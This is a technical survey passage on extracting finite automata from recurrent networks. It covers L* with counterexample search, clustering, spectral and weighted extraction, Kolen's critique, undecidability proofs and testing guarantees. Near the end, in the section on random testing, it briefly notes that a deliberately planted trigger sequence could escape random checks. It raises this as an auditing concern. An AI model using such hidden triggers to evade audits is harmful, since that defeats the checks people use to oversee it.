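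L* records the answers in a table. Each row is a string that leads to a state, each column is an ending to try after it, and each entry records whether the network accepts the two joined together. L* treats rows with identical entries as the same state until it finds an ending that separates them. This is the Myhill-Nerode test with a finite list of endings instead of every possible ending.

Take a network that has learned Tomita 4 perfectly. The table starts with the empty string as its only column, and with rows for the empty string and its extensions a and b. The network accepts all three strings, so the rows are identical and L* proposes a one-state automaton that accepts everything. The counterexample bbb refutes this. L* now adds the endings b and bb as columns. (Versions of the algorithm differ in which endings they add at once.) The row for b no longer matches the row for the empty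 string, so b becomes a state, and L* adds rows for ba and bb. The row for bb is new as well, and so is the row for bbb. The finished table is:

| String | Followed by nothing | Followed by b | Followed by bb | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | accept | accept | 0 |
| b | accept | accept | reject | 1 |
| bb | accept | reject | reject | 2 |
| bbb | reject | reject | reject | dead |
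| a, ba, bba | accept | accept | accept | same as 0 |
| bbba, bbbb | reject | reject | reject | same as dead |

The last two lines give the remaining transitions. For example, bba has the same entries as the empty string, so reading a in state 2 leads back to state 0. L* then proposes the four-state automaton, after running only 19 different strings through the network. If the language is regular and the teacher always answers correctly, L* is guaranteed to find the minimal automaton in time polynomial in the number of states, the alphabet size and the length of the longest counterexample.

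### Answering an equivalence query

A network can't answer an equivalence query directly, since no one can run it on every string. Mayr and Yovine (2018) drew random strings and looked for disagreements, which gives a statistical guarantee. Weiss and colleagues instead compared the proposed automaton with a coarse partition of the network's hidden states, which they refined only when they had to. Their check works as follows:

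1. Explore strings from the shortest upwards, keeping track of the network's hidden state, the cell it falls into, and the state of the proposed automaton. Don't extend a string if its cell has already come up.
2. If the network and the automaton classify a string differently, return it as a counterexample.
3. If two strings u and v fall into the same cell but lead to different automaton states, find an ending s that separates those two states. Run us and vs through the network.
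4. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either string, return that string as a counterexample. Otherwise the cell mixes hidden states that behave differently, so split it and start again.
5. If the exploration finishes without a conflict, accept the automaton.

Suppose L* has proposed the correct automaton for Tomita 4 and all hidden states are still in one cell. The empty string puts the automaton in state 0 and the string b puts it in state 1, but the network's hidden states after these two strings share a cell. The ending bb separates the two automaton states, because the automaton accepts bb and rejects bbb. The network does the same, so the cell must be split and the automaton can stay as it is. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that leaves a wide margin around its boundary, then separates the hidden state after b from the one after the empty string. Each split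 adds exactly one cell, however many hidden units the network has.

Starting with one cell can end the extraction too early. The first automaton proposed for Tomita 4 had a single state that accepts every string, and it would have passed the check because a single state can't conflict with a single cell. Weiss and colleagues added two safeguards. They also tested each automaton on a few known or random strings before accepting it, and they made the first split much more aggressive than the rest, cutting along the ten hidden values that differ most to give up to 1,024 cells. For Tomita 4, the random strings supplied the first counterexample. In a later experiment with both safeguards switched off, most extractions stopped at about two states and agreed with the network on only 54% to 75% of strings.

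The extracted automaton never has more states than the network's behaviour requires, because every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network and L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers so far. It can have too few states, however, because a check that finds no conflicts does not prove equivalence, as Weiss and colleagues point out. In one early experiment, their method accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

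### How the methods compare on the same networks

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples (Extended Version)* (Weiss et al., *Machine Learning*, 2024) tested all three approaches on LSTMs and GRUs, two popular kinds of recurrent network with gates that control how much of the old state survives each step. Weiss and colleagues' method recovered each of the seven Tomita grammars in under a second. L* with only random strings for equivalence queries also recovered all seven, in about ten seconds each, so these grammars are too easy to show that refining a partition is worthwhile.

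They then generated 30 random automata with five or ten states and trained six networks on each. The table below shows some of the results, with each row averaged over ten networks. The alphabet has three letters, and the percentages show agreement with the network on random strings of 100 letters.

| Networks | L* with refinement | Equal intervals, q = 2 | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 units, 5-state language | 10.8 states, 100%, 7 s | 16,868 states, 100%, 100 s | 4.5 states, 85%, 49 s |
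| LSTM, 500 units, 10-state language | 10.0 states, 100%, 16 s | 64,720 states, no answers, 503 s | 11.6 states, 89%, 251 s |
| GRU, 50 units, 5-state language | 5.0 states, 100%, 5 s | 21,359 states, 100%, 102 s | 5.0 states, 100%, 22 s |
| GRU, 500 units, 10-state language | 10.0 states, 100%, 12 s | 82,378 states, no answers, 502 s | 10.0 states, 99%, 93 s |

"No answers" means that the extraction ran out of time with so many transitions missing that the automaton couldn't process any test strings. The k-means column shows the best of seven values of k for each network. Clustering worked about as well as L* on the GRUs trained on five-state languages but much worse on LSTMs, a difference Weiss and colleagues could not explain. Clustering's weaker scores are also less impressive than they look. On one group of LSTMs with a five-letter alphabet, for example, k-means reached 80% agreement,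 but the two-state automata from the experiment without safeguards reached 74% on the same networks.

Searching for counterexamples proved valuable on a harder language, balanced brackets with ordinary letters mixed in. A finite automaton can recognise this language only up to a fixed nesting depth. Random strings are almost never balanced, so random sampling rarely finds a useful counterexample. After 400 seconds, L* with random sampling had reached a depth of two on a GRU and three on an LSTM. L* with refinement reached a depth of eight on both, and most of its counterexamples added one level of nesting. On the GRU, it then found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

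A network trained to recognise simple email addresses gave a similar result. It scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the method found that it also accepted "25.net", which isn't an email address. Random sampling found no counterexamples of its own in 400 seconds, and the k-means automaton rejected every string. L* did not describe this network well either. After almost three minutes it proposed a 134-state automaton whose agreement with the network on the training strings was close to chance.

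The main weakness of L* is that it is designed to reproduce all of a network's behaviour, including its mistakes. If the network has learned a language imperfectly, the automaton grows to include those mistakes. Weiss and colleagues ran the method on 40 networks that were 74% to 79% accurate on average. Depending on the type of network, the automata had 113 to 141 states after 50 seconds and agreed with the networks on about 76% to 86% of strings. After 1,000 seconds, they had 728 to 830 states and agreed on about 81% to 90%. Most of the extra time went into filling in the table.

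### Networks that output probabilities

Many recurrent networks are language models, which give a probability for each possible next symbol instead of accepting or rejecting a whole string. The simplest way to extract an automaton is to set a threshold and accept a string if the network gives at least that probability to every symbol in it and to stopping at the end. L* then works as before, but the automaton depends on the threshold and contains no probabilities.

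A weighted automaton can represent the scores that a network gives to strings. It consists of a starting vector α, a matrix A for each letter and a final vector β, where each position in the vectors corresponds to one state. The score of the string abb is then αᵀ·A_a·A_b·A_b·β. Ayache and colleagues (2018) extracted such automata from language models by spectral learning, which starts from a table like that of L* but with scores as entries. The rank of this table is the number of linearly independent rows. If the rows cover all possible beginnings of a string and the columns all possible endings, the rank equals the smallest number of states a weighted automaton needs to reproduce the scores.

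The L* table for Tomita 4 illustrates this if "accept" scores 1 and "reject" 0. Its distinct rows are (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The first three are linearly independent and the last is the zero vector, so the rank is three. The weighted automaton has states 0, 1 and 2. It needs no dead state because a third consecutive b makes the vector zero, and it stays zero after that.

For a real network, the method fills in a finite part of the table and factorises it with a singular value decomposition, which ranks the independent directions by importance. The scores of a trained network rarely fit a small automaton exactly, so the user has to choose how many directions to keep. Keeping more gives an automaton that matches the network more closely but has more states. Spectral learning needs only the network's scores, but the automaton can be hard to read because its weights may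 be negative and a single letter can spread weight over every state.

Okudono and colleagues (2020) also began with spectral learning but used the network's hidden states. They fitted a regression that predicts the automaton's vector from the hidden state, and used it in an adapted equivalence check to find strings on which the network and the automaton disagree.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted L* instead, to get automata in which each letter leads to exactly one next state. They replaced the accept and reject entries with conditional probabilities, the probability of an ending given what came before it. The probability of a whole string is a poor measure because it shrinks with length. If a model gives each letter a probability of 0.4 and stops with probability 0.2, a particular string of 50 letters has a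 probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻²¹, and it is easy to miss differences between numbers that small. Conditional probabilities stay large enough to compare however long the string is.

Weiss and colleagues also allowed a tolerance, so that small differences between rows don't create new states. But with a tolerance of 0.1, rows with 0.40 and 0.56 both match a row with 0.48 without matching each other, so the number of states depends on how the algorithm groups the rows as well as on the network. The researchers report that their automata often predicted the next symbol better than the alternatives they compared.

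Natural language poses a further problem because its alphabet is so large. L* needs a row for every combination of a state and a letter, so if each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary counts as a letter, an automaton with 100 states needs five million rows. Researchers have applied weighted extraction based on clustering to natural-language tasks, but extraction has worked better on a smaller problem, the spelling of individual words.

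Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, extracted transducers, which are automata that write output as they read input. One task was inflection, such as turning "run" plus "third person singular present" into "runs". They trained simple recurrent networks with a penalty meant to encourage distinct internal states, then clustered the hidden states with k-means. They split any cluster in which the same letter often led to conflicting results, an idea they took from Weiss and colleagues.

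On new words, the extracted transducers were 94% accurate for Tajik and 87% for Cebuano, the same as transducers that experts had written by hand in about forty hours each. For Tagalog they were only 38% accurate, while the experts' version reached 78%. In nearly every language, though not Swahili, the extracted transducers were more accurate than those from two older algorithms that learn directly from examples. These figures measure accuracy on the task, not how closely each transducer follows its network.

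### Merging states in a tree of examples

A third approach starts with an automaton that is much too large. Merrill and Tsilivis, whose 2022 paper supplied one version of the Tomita 4 example, run a set of strings through the network and arrange them in a tree, with one state for each prefix. The strings abba and abbb share the states for the empty string, a, ab and abb, and then branch. Each state is labelled with the network's hidden state at that point. The algorithm then merges states whose hidden states lie within a chosen distance of each other. In the tree for Tomita 4, the states for a and abba would merge if the network's hidden state is nearly the same after both strings. Merging them creates a loop that lets the automaton read longer strings.

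*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extended this method to very large or infinite alphabets, such as the real numbers. In a lattice automaton, each transition is labelled with an interval instead of a letter, so one transition can cover every number from 0 to 10. Each state has a box that contains all the hidden states merged into it. Two states can merge only if both accept or both reject and the centres of their boxes point in nearly the same direction.

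They tested the method on the ordinary Tomita grammars and on versions that use numbers between −10 and 10. The numerical Tomita 4, for example, forbids three negative numbers in a row. They report 100% agreement between automaton and network on all 14 languages. The automaton for each grammar had the same number of states in both versions. For Tomita 4 it had three, the same as the minimal automaton without its dead state.

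The numerical test is easier than it sounds, because the user has to divide the inputs into classes beforehand. The natural division here is into negative and non-negative numbers. These two classes replace the two letters, so the task is nearly the same as the original one. If the division is too coarse, the algorithm can detect that two sequences from the same classes received different answers, but the user then has to find a finer division.

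### What each method needs, guarantees and costs

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal intervals | hidden states and a value for q | nothing beyond the strings explored | up to qᴺ cells |
| k-means | sampled hidden states and a value for k | nothing beyond the strings explored | repeated clustering to choose k |
| L* with refinement | a network to query, its hidden states and a few test strings | no more states than the network's behaviour requires | a table that grows quickly if the network makes mistakes |
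| Spectral learning | the network's scores and a choice of rank | exact recovery if the scores are exact and the table has the full rank | factorising a large table, and an automaton that is hard to read |
| State merging | recorded strings with their hidden states, and a distance | acceptance of every recorded string that the network accepts | comparing many pairs of states |

None of these guarantees ensures that the extracted automaton is exactly equivalent to the trained network. If the network has learned a small regular language well, the choice of method mostly affects speed and how much tuning is needed. If it has learned the language imperfectly, partitioning can hide its mistakes and return the intended grammar, while L* tends to find them and return a large automaton.

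## How can one tell whether an extracted automaton is really the network's own?

A method that divides a network's hidden states into finitely many cells will return an automaton even if the network doesn't work like one. John Kolen, in *Fool's Gold* (1993), warned that this automaton can be an illusion, because nearby hidden states can later diverge widely and because the observer's choice of cells can determine what kind of machine the network appears to be.

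### Nearby states with different futures

Clustering merges hidden states that lie close together, even if some continuation of the input would give them different outputs. This is unsafe in systems that are sensitive to initial conditions, where nearby states move apart exponentially until they are scattered over the whole region the system can reach.

One of Kolen's examples is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at each step and drops anything before the decimal point. The output is A if the number is in the lowest third of the range, B in the middle third and C in the top third. Two nearly identical starting values behave as follows:

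| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 0.200 | 0.200 A | 0.400 B | 0.800 C | 0.600 B | 0.200 A | 0.400 B | 0.800 C | 0.600 B |
| Start at 0.201 | 0.201 A | 0.402 B | 0.804 C | 0.608 B | 0.216 A | 0.432 B | 0.864 C | 0.728 C |

An extraction method that puts both starting values in one cell can't predict the output at step 7. Making the cells a thousand times smaller only postpones the problem by about ten steps, because the difference between the values doubles at each step and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024.

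Kolen showed the same effect in a recurrent network with three hidden units and no input, whose output is A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. He started it from a thousand hidden states within a ball of radius 0.01. After one step they all gave B, but by the seventh step some gave A and others B, and after fifty steps they had spread as far as the network's states ever do. An observer who had put the ball in one cell would see what seemed to be a single state leading sometimes to A and sometimes to B. Kolen thought it was probably intractable to tell a small machine with such random-looking transitions from a deterministic machine with very many states.

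The procedure of Giles and colleagues would hide the problem. It takes each cell's transitions from the first hidden state that reached the cell, so it would always return a deterministic automaton. L* is less open to this objection because it distinguishes states by the network's outputs rather than by distance. On a chaotic network, it would keep finding new states. But Kolen specified his network's weights directly, so his example shows that recurrent networks can be chaotic, but not how often trained ones are.

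### Regions chosen by the observer

Kolen's other example is a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes r if the dot is in the right half of the circle and l if it is in the left half. If the dot turns 50 degrees between observations, the record contains sequences such as rrrrllll, rrrllll and rrrrlll. At any fixed speed, the number of r's and the number of l's in each sequence differ by at most one. Kolen collected the sequences for all speeds into one language, which is context-free but not regular because recognising it requires comparing two counts that can be arbitrarily large.

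If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, each turn produces a run of r's, a run of c's and a run of l's, all of nearly equal length. The resulting language isn't even context-free, since a context-free grammar can't match three unbounded counts. The same wheel now seems to need a more powerful kind of grammar. Kolen concluded that the researcher's bias makes a dynamical system equivalent to a finite automaton.

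That conclusion is too strong for a trained recogniser. The non-regular languages in the example come from a population of wheels. A single dot that turns 50 degrees at a time returns to its starting point after 36 observations, so an automaton with 36 states describes it however the observer divides the circle. A recogniser's output also divides its hidden states into accepting and rejecting states, so the observer can't change which strings the network accepts. Kolen's argument does apply to claims that a particular region inside the network "is" a state of the grammar. He also accepted that the network's real dynamics may not matter to an engineer who only wants a good automaton and will discard the network afterwards.

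### Starting from accept and reject

Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, let the network's own output determine the regions. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the hidden states that the network can reach into accepting and rejecting ones.
2. If the same letter takes some states in a region to one region and some to another, split the region accordingly.
3. Repeat until no region needs splitting.

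In a network that has learned to reject exactly the strings containing bbb, the letter b takes the accepting states reached after two consecutive b's to the rejecting region, so the procedure splits these states into their own region. The letter b then takes the states reached after one b into this new region, so they are split from the remaining accepting states. Each letter now takes each region into a single region, and the procedure stops with the correct four states.

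Blair and Pollack proved that if the procedure stops, the automaton matches the network on every string. The network's hidden state starts in the region of the automaton's starting state, and each letter takes both to the same next region, so they end the string in the same region. They then give the same answer, because the network either accepts at every point in a region or rejects at every point in it. If the network's language isn't regular, the procedure keeps splitting regions and never stops.

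In practice they couldn't calculate the regions exactly, so they approximated the space of hidden states with a grid of points. They ran the procedure at two resolutions and took a stable number of states as evidence that the network was a finite automaton, and rapid growth as evidence that it wasn't. They tested seven networks with two hidden units each, one for each Tomita grammar, as soon as the network had learned its training strings:

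| Tomita grammar | States in the minimal automaton | Largest automaton, 200 × 200 grid | Largest automaton, 500 × 500 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 341 | 881 |
| 3 | 5 | 272 | 808 |
| 4 | 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 |
| 5 | 4 | 21 | 7 |
| 6 | 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 |
| 7 | 5 | 264 | 806 |

Five of the seven networks had learned their training strings without becoming small automata. With more training, the networks for Tomita 4 and 6 settled on the minimal automaton, but the other three still hadn't become regular after 10,000 passes through the training data. For Tomita 4, the change happened in a single pass that moved the weights by a distance of only 0.004. Just before that pass, the largest automaton extracted on the fine grid had 2,564 states. Just after it, the procedure returned the correct four states.

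The network for Tomita 5 is harder to interpret because its automaton shrank at the higher resolution. Blair and Pollack took this as a sign that the network was regular but that a coarse grid couldn't show it. The network's hidden states formed no obvious clusters, so a network can apparently behave like a finite automaton without the structure that clustering methods rely on.

Blair and Pollack describe the test as strong empirical evidence, not formal proof. It also becomes impractical for larger networks, as does using equal intervals. Since any network on a real computer is technically a finite automaton, "not regular" here means that the description keeps growing as the precision increases. They trained their networks on Tomita's original short lists of strings, and suggest that more comprehensive training sets might steer networks towards regular languages.

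### Clusters in untrained networks

Even well-separated clusters don't show that a network has learned anything. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland noticed that recurrent networks form clusters before any training, and Kolen used this to argue against interpreting clusters as states the network had learned. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004), in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explained where the clusters come from.

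Training usually starts from small random weights. If the weights are small enough, reading the same letter from any two hidden states multiplies the distance between them by at most some constant C below 1. If there are N units with values between 0 and 1, no two states are more than √N apart. Two strings with the same last L letters therefore lead to hidden states at most Cᴸ√N apart. For 16 units, C = 0.5 and L = 10, this is 4/1,024, or about 0.004. The hidden states therefore form clusters according to the most recent letters.

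Clustering the hidden states of an untrained network on strings of a's and b's could easily produce separate clusters for strings that end in a, in one b, in two b's and in three or more. These look like the four states of the automaton for Tomita 4, and the first three have the right transitions until bbb occurs. The fourth has a wrong transition, because reading a after bbb takes the network back to the first cluster, whereas the correct automaton stays in its dead state.

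Tiňo and colleagues measured how useful such clusters are. They ran a network over a training sequence, grouped its hidden states with k-means, and counted which symbols followed each cluster. To predict, they ran the network on new symbols and used the counts for the cluster containing its hidden state. The network still computes the transitions, so this is not yet an automaton. But a machine whose state depends only on the last L symbols is a finite automaton, and *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, a related paper, describes extracting such "finite memory machines" from untrained networks.

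They tested the method on two sequences of four symbols, using networks with 16 hidden units and averaging over ten runs. In the table, 0 means perfect prediction and 1 is the score for guessing all four symbols with equal probability.

| Model | Chaotic laser | Nested language |
|---|---|---|
| Best variable-length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters from untrained networks | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trained networks | 0.14 | 0.52 |
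| Clusters from trained networks | 0.14 | 0.51 |

A variable-length Markov model predicts the next symbol from recent ones, using a longer history only where that improves the prediction. On the laser data, clusters from untrained networks gave about 97% of the improvement over guessing that was eventually reached with training. Even if an automaton extracted from the trained network had performed well, it would have revealed little about what training had added. Training made a much larger difference on the nested language, in which the second half of each string mirrors the first, and brought the score close to the theoretical limit of 0.477.

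Tiňo and colleagues propose applying the same extraction method to the network before training, fitting a Markov model to the data, and crediting training only with the improvement over both baselines. This comparison would not have detected Blair and Pollack's irregular networks, which had learned their training strings but were not yet automata.

### Two correct explanations of one network

The minimal automaton for a regular language is unique, so two correct extractions of what a network accepts must agree once they are minimised. Explanations of how a network works have no such guarantee. Suppose a feedforward network should switch on if exactly one of two inputs is on, and has four hidden units:

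| Hidden unit | On when | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|
| P | at least one input is on | +1 |
| Q | both inputs are on | −1 |
| R | only the first input is on | +1 |
| S | only the second input is on | +1 |

The output switches on if the total is at least 1. P and Q still give the right answer on all four possible inputs if we switch off R and S, and they compute "at least one, but not both". R and S also give the right answer on all four if we switch off P and Q instead, but they compute "only the first, or only the second". Each pair is a circuit in the usual sense, a small part of the network that suffices for the behaviour when the rest is off. The two circuits share no units and use different algorithms. A researcher who stopped at the first circuit that worked would report that one as the network's method.

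Intervening on the running network can expose the mistake. With only the first input on, the explanation based on P and Q predicts that forcing P off will switch off the output. The output stays on because R still contributes 1. The explanation based on R and S fails in the same way if one forces R off. A description must include both circuits to predict both results.

One useful intervention on a recurrent network is to replace its hidden state with the centre of that state's cluster after every letter. If the answers stay the same, the differences within clusters don't matter, at least for the strings tested. Kolen's chaotic network would fail this test within a few steps. An untrained network with small weights could pass it, so the test can't replace the baseline. Replacing the hidden state that follows b with the one that follows bb is less informative. Every recurrent network would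 then continue as if it had read bb, because the hidden state is all that it carries forward.

Another test is to change only the part of the hidden state that is supposed to hold one piece of information. For example, if a network tracks both the current run of b's and whether the string has even length, changing the part for the run should change when the network rejects but not its record of whether the length is even.

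### What no algorithm can decide

With unlimited precision, recurrent networks can run any computer program. Siegelmann and a colleague proved this by storing a stack of binary digits in one hidden unit, as a fraction in base 4. The stack 1, 0, 1 becomes 1/4 + 0/16 + 1/64 = 17/64. To put another 1 on top, the network divides the fraction by 4 and adds 1/4, which gives 81/256. Two such stacks and some control units can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

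Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, used this construction to prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a recurrent language model and a weighted automaton are equivalent. Their networks have rational weights and a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. The proof needs only one letter, a:

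1. Take an automaton with one state that, at each step, either writes another a or stops, each with probability 1/2.
2. Take any program, and build a network that runs one step of it per letter. One hidden unit stays at 0 until the program finishes and then becomes 1.
3. Connect this unit to the output so that the network also continues or stops with probability 1/2 while the unit is 0, but continues with probability 2/3 when it is 1.

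The network and the automaton are equivalent if and only if the program never finishes. Deciding whether an arbitrary program finishes is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve. If the program finishes after a billion steps, the network matches a one-state automaton on every string shorter than a billion symbols. A similar construction works for a network that only accepts or rejects. If it accepts when the special unit is 1, it is equivalent to an automaton that rejects every string if and only if the program never finishes.

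It follows that no algorithm can compute any distance between such networks and automata, since a distance is zero only when the two are equivalent. Marzouk and de la Higuera also considered an easier case, in which the network is consistent, meaning that its probabilities for all finite strings add up to 1. A language model can fail this condition by giving some probability to never stopping. Their main results are:

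| Network | Question | All strings | Strings up to a given length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any ReLU language model | Does it match the automaton exactly? | undecidable | EXP-hard |
| Consistent language model, any computable activation function | Do the two probabilities of some string differ by more than c? | decidable | NP-hard |

In the second row, the automaton is also consistent and c is greater than zero. The algorithm for all strings goes through them one by one, adding up their probabilities under each model. For c = 0.01, it can stop once both totals reach 99%, because no remaining string can then have a probability above 1% under either model. The algorithm always finishes, but there may be no useful limit on how long it takes. It can't check exact equivalence, because for c = 0 it might never stop. The network in the halting proof seems to be consistent, since it stops with probability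 1/2 or 1/3 at every step, so exact equivalence would remain undecidable for consistent networks.

The two hardness results for strings of limited length are less discouraging than they look. EXP-hard problems provably have no algorithm that is fast in every case. But the proof uses a one-letter alphabet, which has only m + 1 strings of length up to m. Checking them all is slow only because m can be enormous compared with the number of digits needed to write it down.

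The proof of NP-hardness uses a network with no working memory. If ε, a parameter of the construction, is 0.1, the network gives each of two letters a probability of 0.4 at every step and stops with probability 0.2. The difficulty comes from the automaton, whose probabilities encode a logical formula. The automaton gives a string representing an assignment of true and false at most four times the probability that the network gives it, and reaches this limit only if the assignment satisfies every clause. Finding the largest difference between the two probabilities therefore solves the satisfiability problem. This automaton is nondeterministic, meaning that one letter can lead to several states, so the result doesn't show that checking a small deterministic automaton is hard.

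In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied similar questions about networks without an automaton for comparison. They proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a ReLU language model is consistent, so one can't always check whether the easier case applies. They also proved that no algorithm can decide whether two such networks are equivalent or find the smallest network equivalent to a given one. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves the last point by considering whether a network needs any hidden units. A language model without hidden units can't change its probabilities over time, so a network built to change them when a program finishes can do without hidden units only if the program never finishes. For finite automata, efficient algorithms can find the smallest equivalent automaton.

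Undecidability rules out a method that works for every network, but a proof may still be possible for a particular one. Real networks also have finite precision. The base-4 stack needs two bits for each digit, so a 16-bit unit can hold only eight digits. Finite precision makes every question in the table decidable in principle, but there may be far too many hidden states to enumerate. Marzouk and de la Higuera argue that their NP-hardness result holds even if each weight and hidden value uses only two bits.

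Searching for circuits is hard too. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies this search using complexity theory. Checking even one candidate circuit on every on-off input can require solving a satisfiability problem, as in Golea's result on rule extraction. Finding the smallest circuit also means choosing among subsets of units, and 30 units have more than a billion subsets. Like the other hardness results, this one concerns the worst case, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

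### What random testing guarantees

Random testing gives a weaker guarantee that doesn't depend on the size of the network. Suppose an automaton disagrees with the network on more than a fraction ε of strings, weighted by how often the sampling procedure produces them. The probability that the two agree on all n random strings is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn).

L* may propose several automata before one passes, and each test carries some risk of accepting a bad one. To keep the total risk below δ, one can allow a risk of δ/2 for the first test, δ/4 for the second and δ/2ⁱ for the i-th. Setting e^(−εn) equal to δ/2ⁱ gives the number of strings needed:

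n = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and i = 5, this is 100 × (3.00 + 3.47), or about 650 strings. If the automaton agrees with the network on all of them, and earlier tests followed the same rule, one can be 95% confident that the two agree on at least 99% of strings drawn the same way.

The guarantee barely constrains the automaton's behaviour on strings that the sampling procedure rarely produces. Suppose the procedure adds random letters and stops with probability 0.1 before each one. Only about one string in 38,000 then has 100 letters or more. An automaton that is wrong about every such string is still right about more than 99.99% of samples, and a test with 650 strings would miss the problem about 98% of the time. Reducing ε enough to rule out this error would take about 243,000 strings, or about nine billion if the errors began at 200 letters.

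Drawing longer strings solves that problem but can still miss rare patterns. Suppose a network misbehaves only after one particular 20-letter sequence of a's and b's. A random string of 100 letters has at most a one in 13,000 chance of containing that sequence, so 650 such strings would reveal the misbehaviour at most about 5% of the time. An auditor might care about this kind of behaviour, especially if someone had planted it.

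A directed search for counterexamples, like that of Weiss and colleagues, can find errors that random sampling misses. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on that string. Unlike random testing, however, a search that finds no counterexamples doesn't estimate how often the network and the automaton agree. Using both methods makes sense, as does drawing random strings from several distributions, including one that visits every state and transition of the proposed automaton.

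### Networks that allow a proof

For some restricted classes of network, a finite test can show whether an extracted automaton matches the network on strings of every length. The bound that Tiňo and colleagues derived for small weights makes such a test possible. In the earlier example of a network with 16 hidden units, two input letters and C = 0.5, the hidden state after any string is within about 0.004 of the state the network would reach by reading only the last ten letters. There are 1,024 strings of ten letters. If none of them brings the output so close to its threshold that a shift of 0.004 in the hidden state could change the answer, the network's answers on these strings determine its answer on every longer string. The 1,023 shorter strings can be checked directly, so 2,047 runs are then enough to prove that the network is exactly equivalent to a finite automaton.

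But such a network can't learn Tomita 4. The string bbb followed by ten a's and the string aaa followed by ten a's have the same last ten letters, but only the second belongs to the language. Using more than ten letters doesn't help, because the correct automaton has to remember bbb however many letters follow. Marzouk and de la Higuera regard this kind of trade-off, between how much a class of networks can compute and how much an algorithm can establish about all its members, as unavoidable.

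For languages that need permanent memory, a proof has to show that the hidden state never drifts out of the region that corresponds to its automaton state. Blair and Pollack cite a partial guarantee from Casey (1996) that if a network robustly models a finite automaton, the grid method of Giles and colleagues will find that automaton at a fine enough resolution. But the guarantee provides no way to tell from a finite number of test strings whether a network robustly models an automaton.

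## Which training conditions make a network's internal states discrete?

A recurrent network is exactly equivalent to a finite automaton, on strings of every length, if its hidden states fall into cells that meet three requirements:

1. There are finitely many cells, no two of them overlap, and the starting hidden state lies in one of them.
2. For each cell and each letter, the network's update takes every point of the cell into the same next cell.
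3. The network gives the same answer at every point of a cell.

Blair and Pollack's argument for regions found by repeated splitting works for any cells like these. The automaton has one state per cell, and its transitions follow the way each letter moves the cells. The proof is by induction on the length of the string. The network's hidden state starts in the cell for the automaton's starting state. If the hidden state is in the cell for the automaton's current state after n letters, the second requirement ensures that this is still true after n + 1. The third requirement ensures that the network and the automaton then give the same answer.

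*DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, part of an online textbook, gives the requirement on the update as fₖ(Xⱼ) ⊆ Xᵢ, where Xⱼ is the cell for state j, fₖ is the update for letter k, and i is the state that the automaton reaches from j on that letter. This means the update must send every point in Xⱼ to a point in Xᵢ. With eight cells and three letters, there are only 24 moves to check, each involving a single letter rather than a long string.

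Any network that recognises a regular language perfectly meets this condition, because its reachable hidden states map onto the states of the minimal automaton. But the cells may be so intricate that nobody could describe them or check where the network maps them. The condition is useful when the cells have simple shapes, such as boxes that confine each hidden unit to a range of values. Whether a network has such cells depends on its training.

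### One unit that stores one bit

The smallest example has a single hidden unit with the update h′ = tanh(2h + b), where h is the unit's value, 2 is the weight of its connection to itself, and b is the input from the current letter. Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. With b = 0, every positive starting value moves towards 0.957 and every negative one towards −0.957. Each update shrinks a small error to about a sixth of its size near these two stable values, but almost doubles it near zero.

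This unit can recognise Tomita 1, the language of strings that contain only 1s. Let the letter 1 give b = 0 and the letter 0 give b = −3, start at 0.957, and accept if h is positive. The upper cell runs from 0.707 to 1 and the lower cell from −1 to −0.707. Because tanh always increases, the two ends of a cell show where the whole cell goes:

| Cell | On 1, goes to | On 0, goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (0.707 to 1) | 0.888 to 0.964, upper | −0.920 to −0.762, lower |
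| Lower (−1 to −0.707) | −0.964 to −0.888, lower | −0.9999 to −0.9997, lower |

These four checks prove that the network recognises Tomita 1 on strings of every length. By contrast, the network that Watrous and Kuhn trained on this language made no errors on short strings but failed on a string of 100 ones.

In a trained network, a letter that should leave the bit unchanged will rarely give an input of exactly zero. The unit still keeps the bit if the input b is smaller than about 0.533 in size. If h is at least 0.707 and b is at least −0.533, then 2h + b is at least 0.881, and tanh(0.881) is 0.707, so the value stays in the upper cell. The same holds for the lower cell with the signs reversed. The bit is kept over a string of any length, even if the input varies within these limits.

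A persistent input beyond the limit eventually flips the bit, but not at once:

| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input −0.5 at every step | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Input −0.6 at every step | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.15 | −0.30 |

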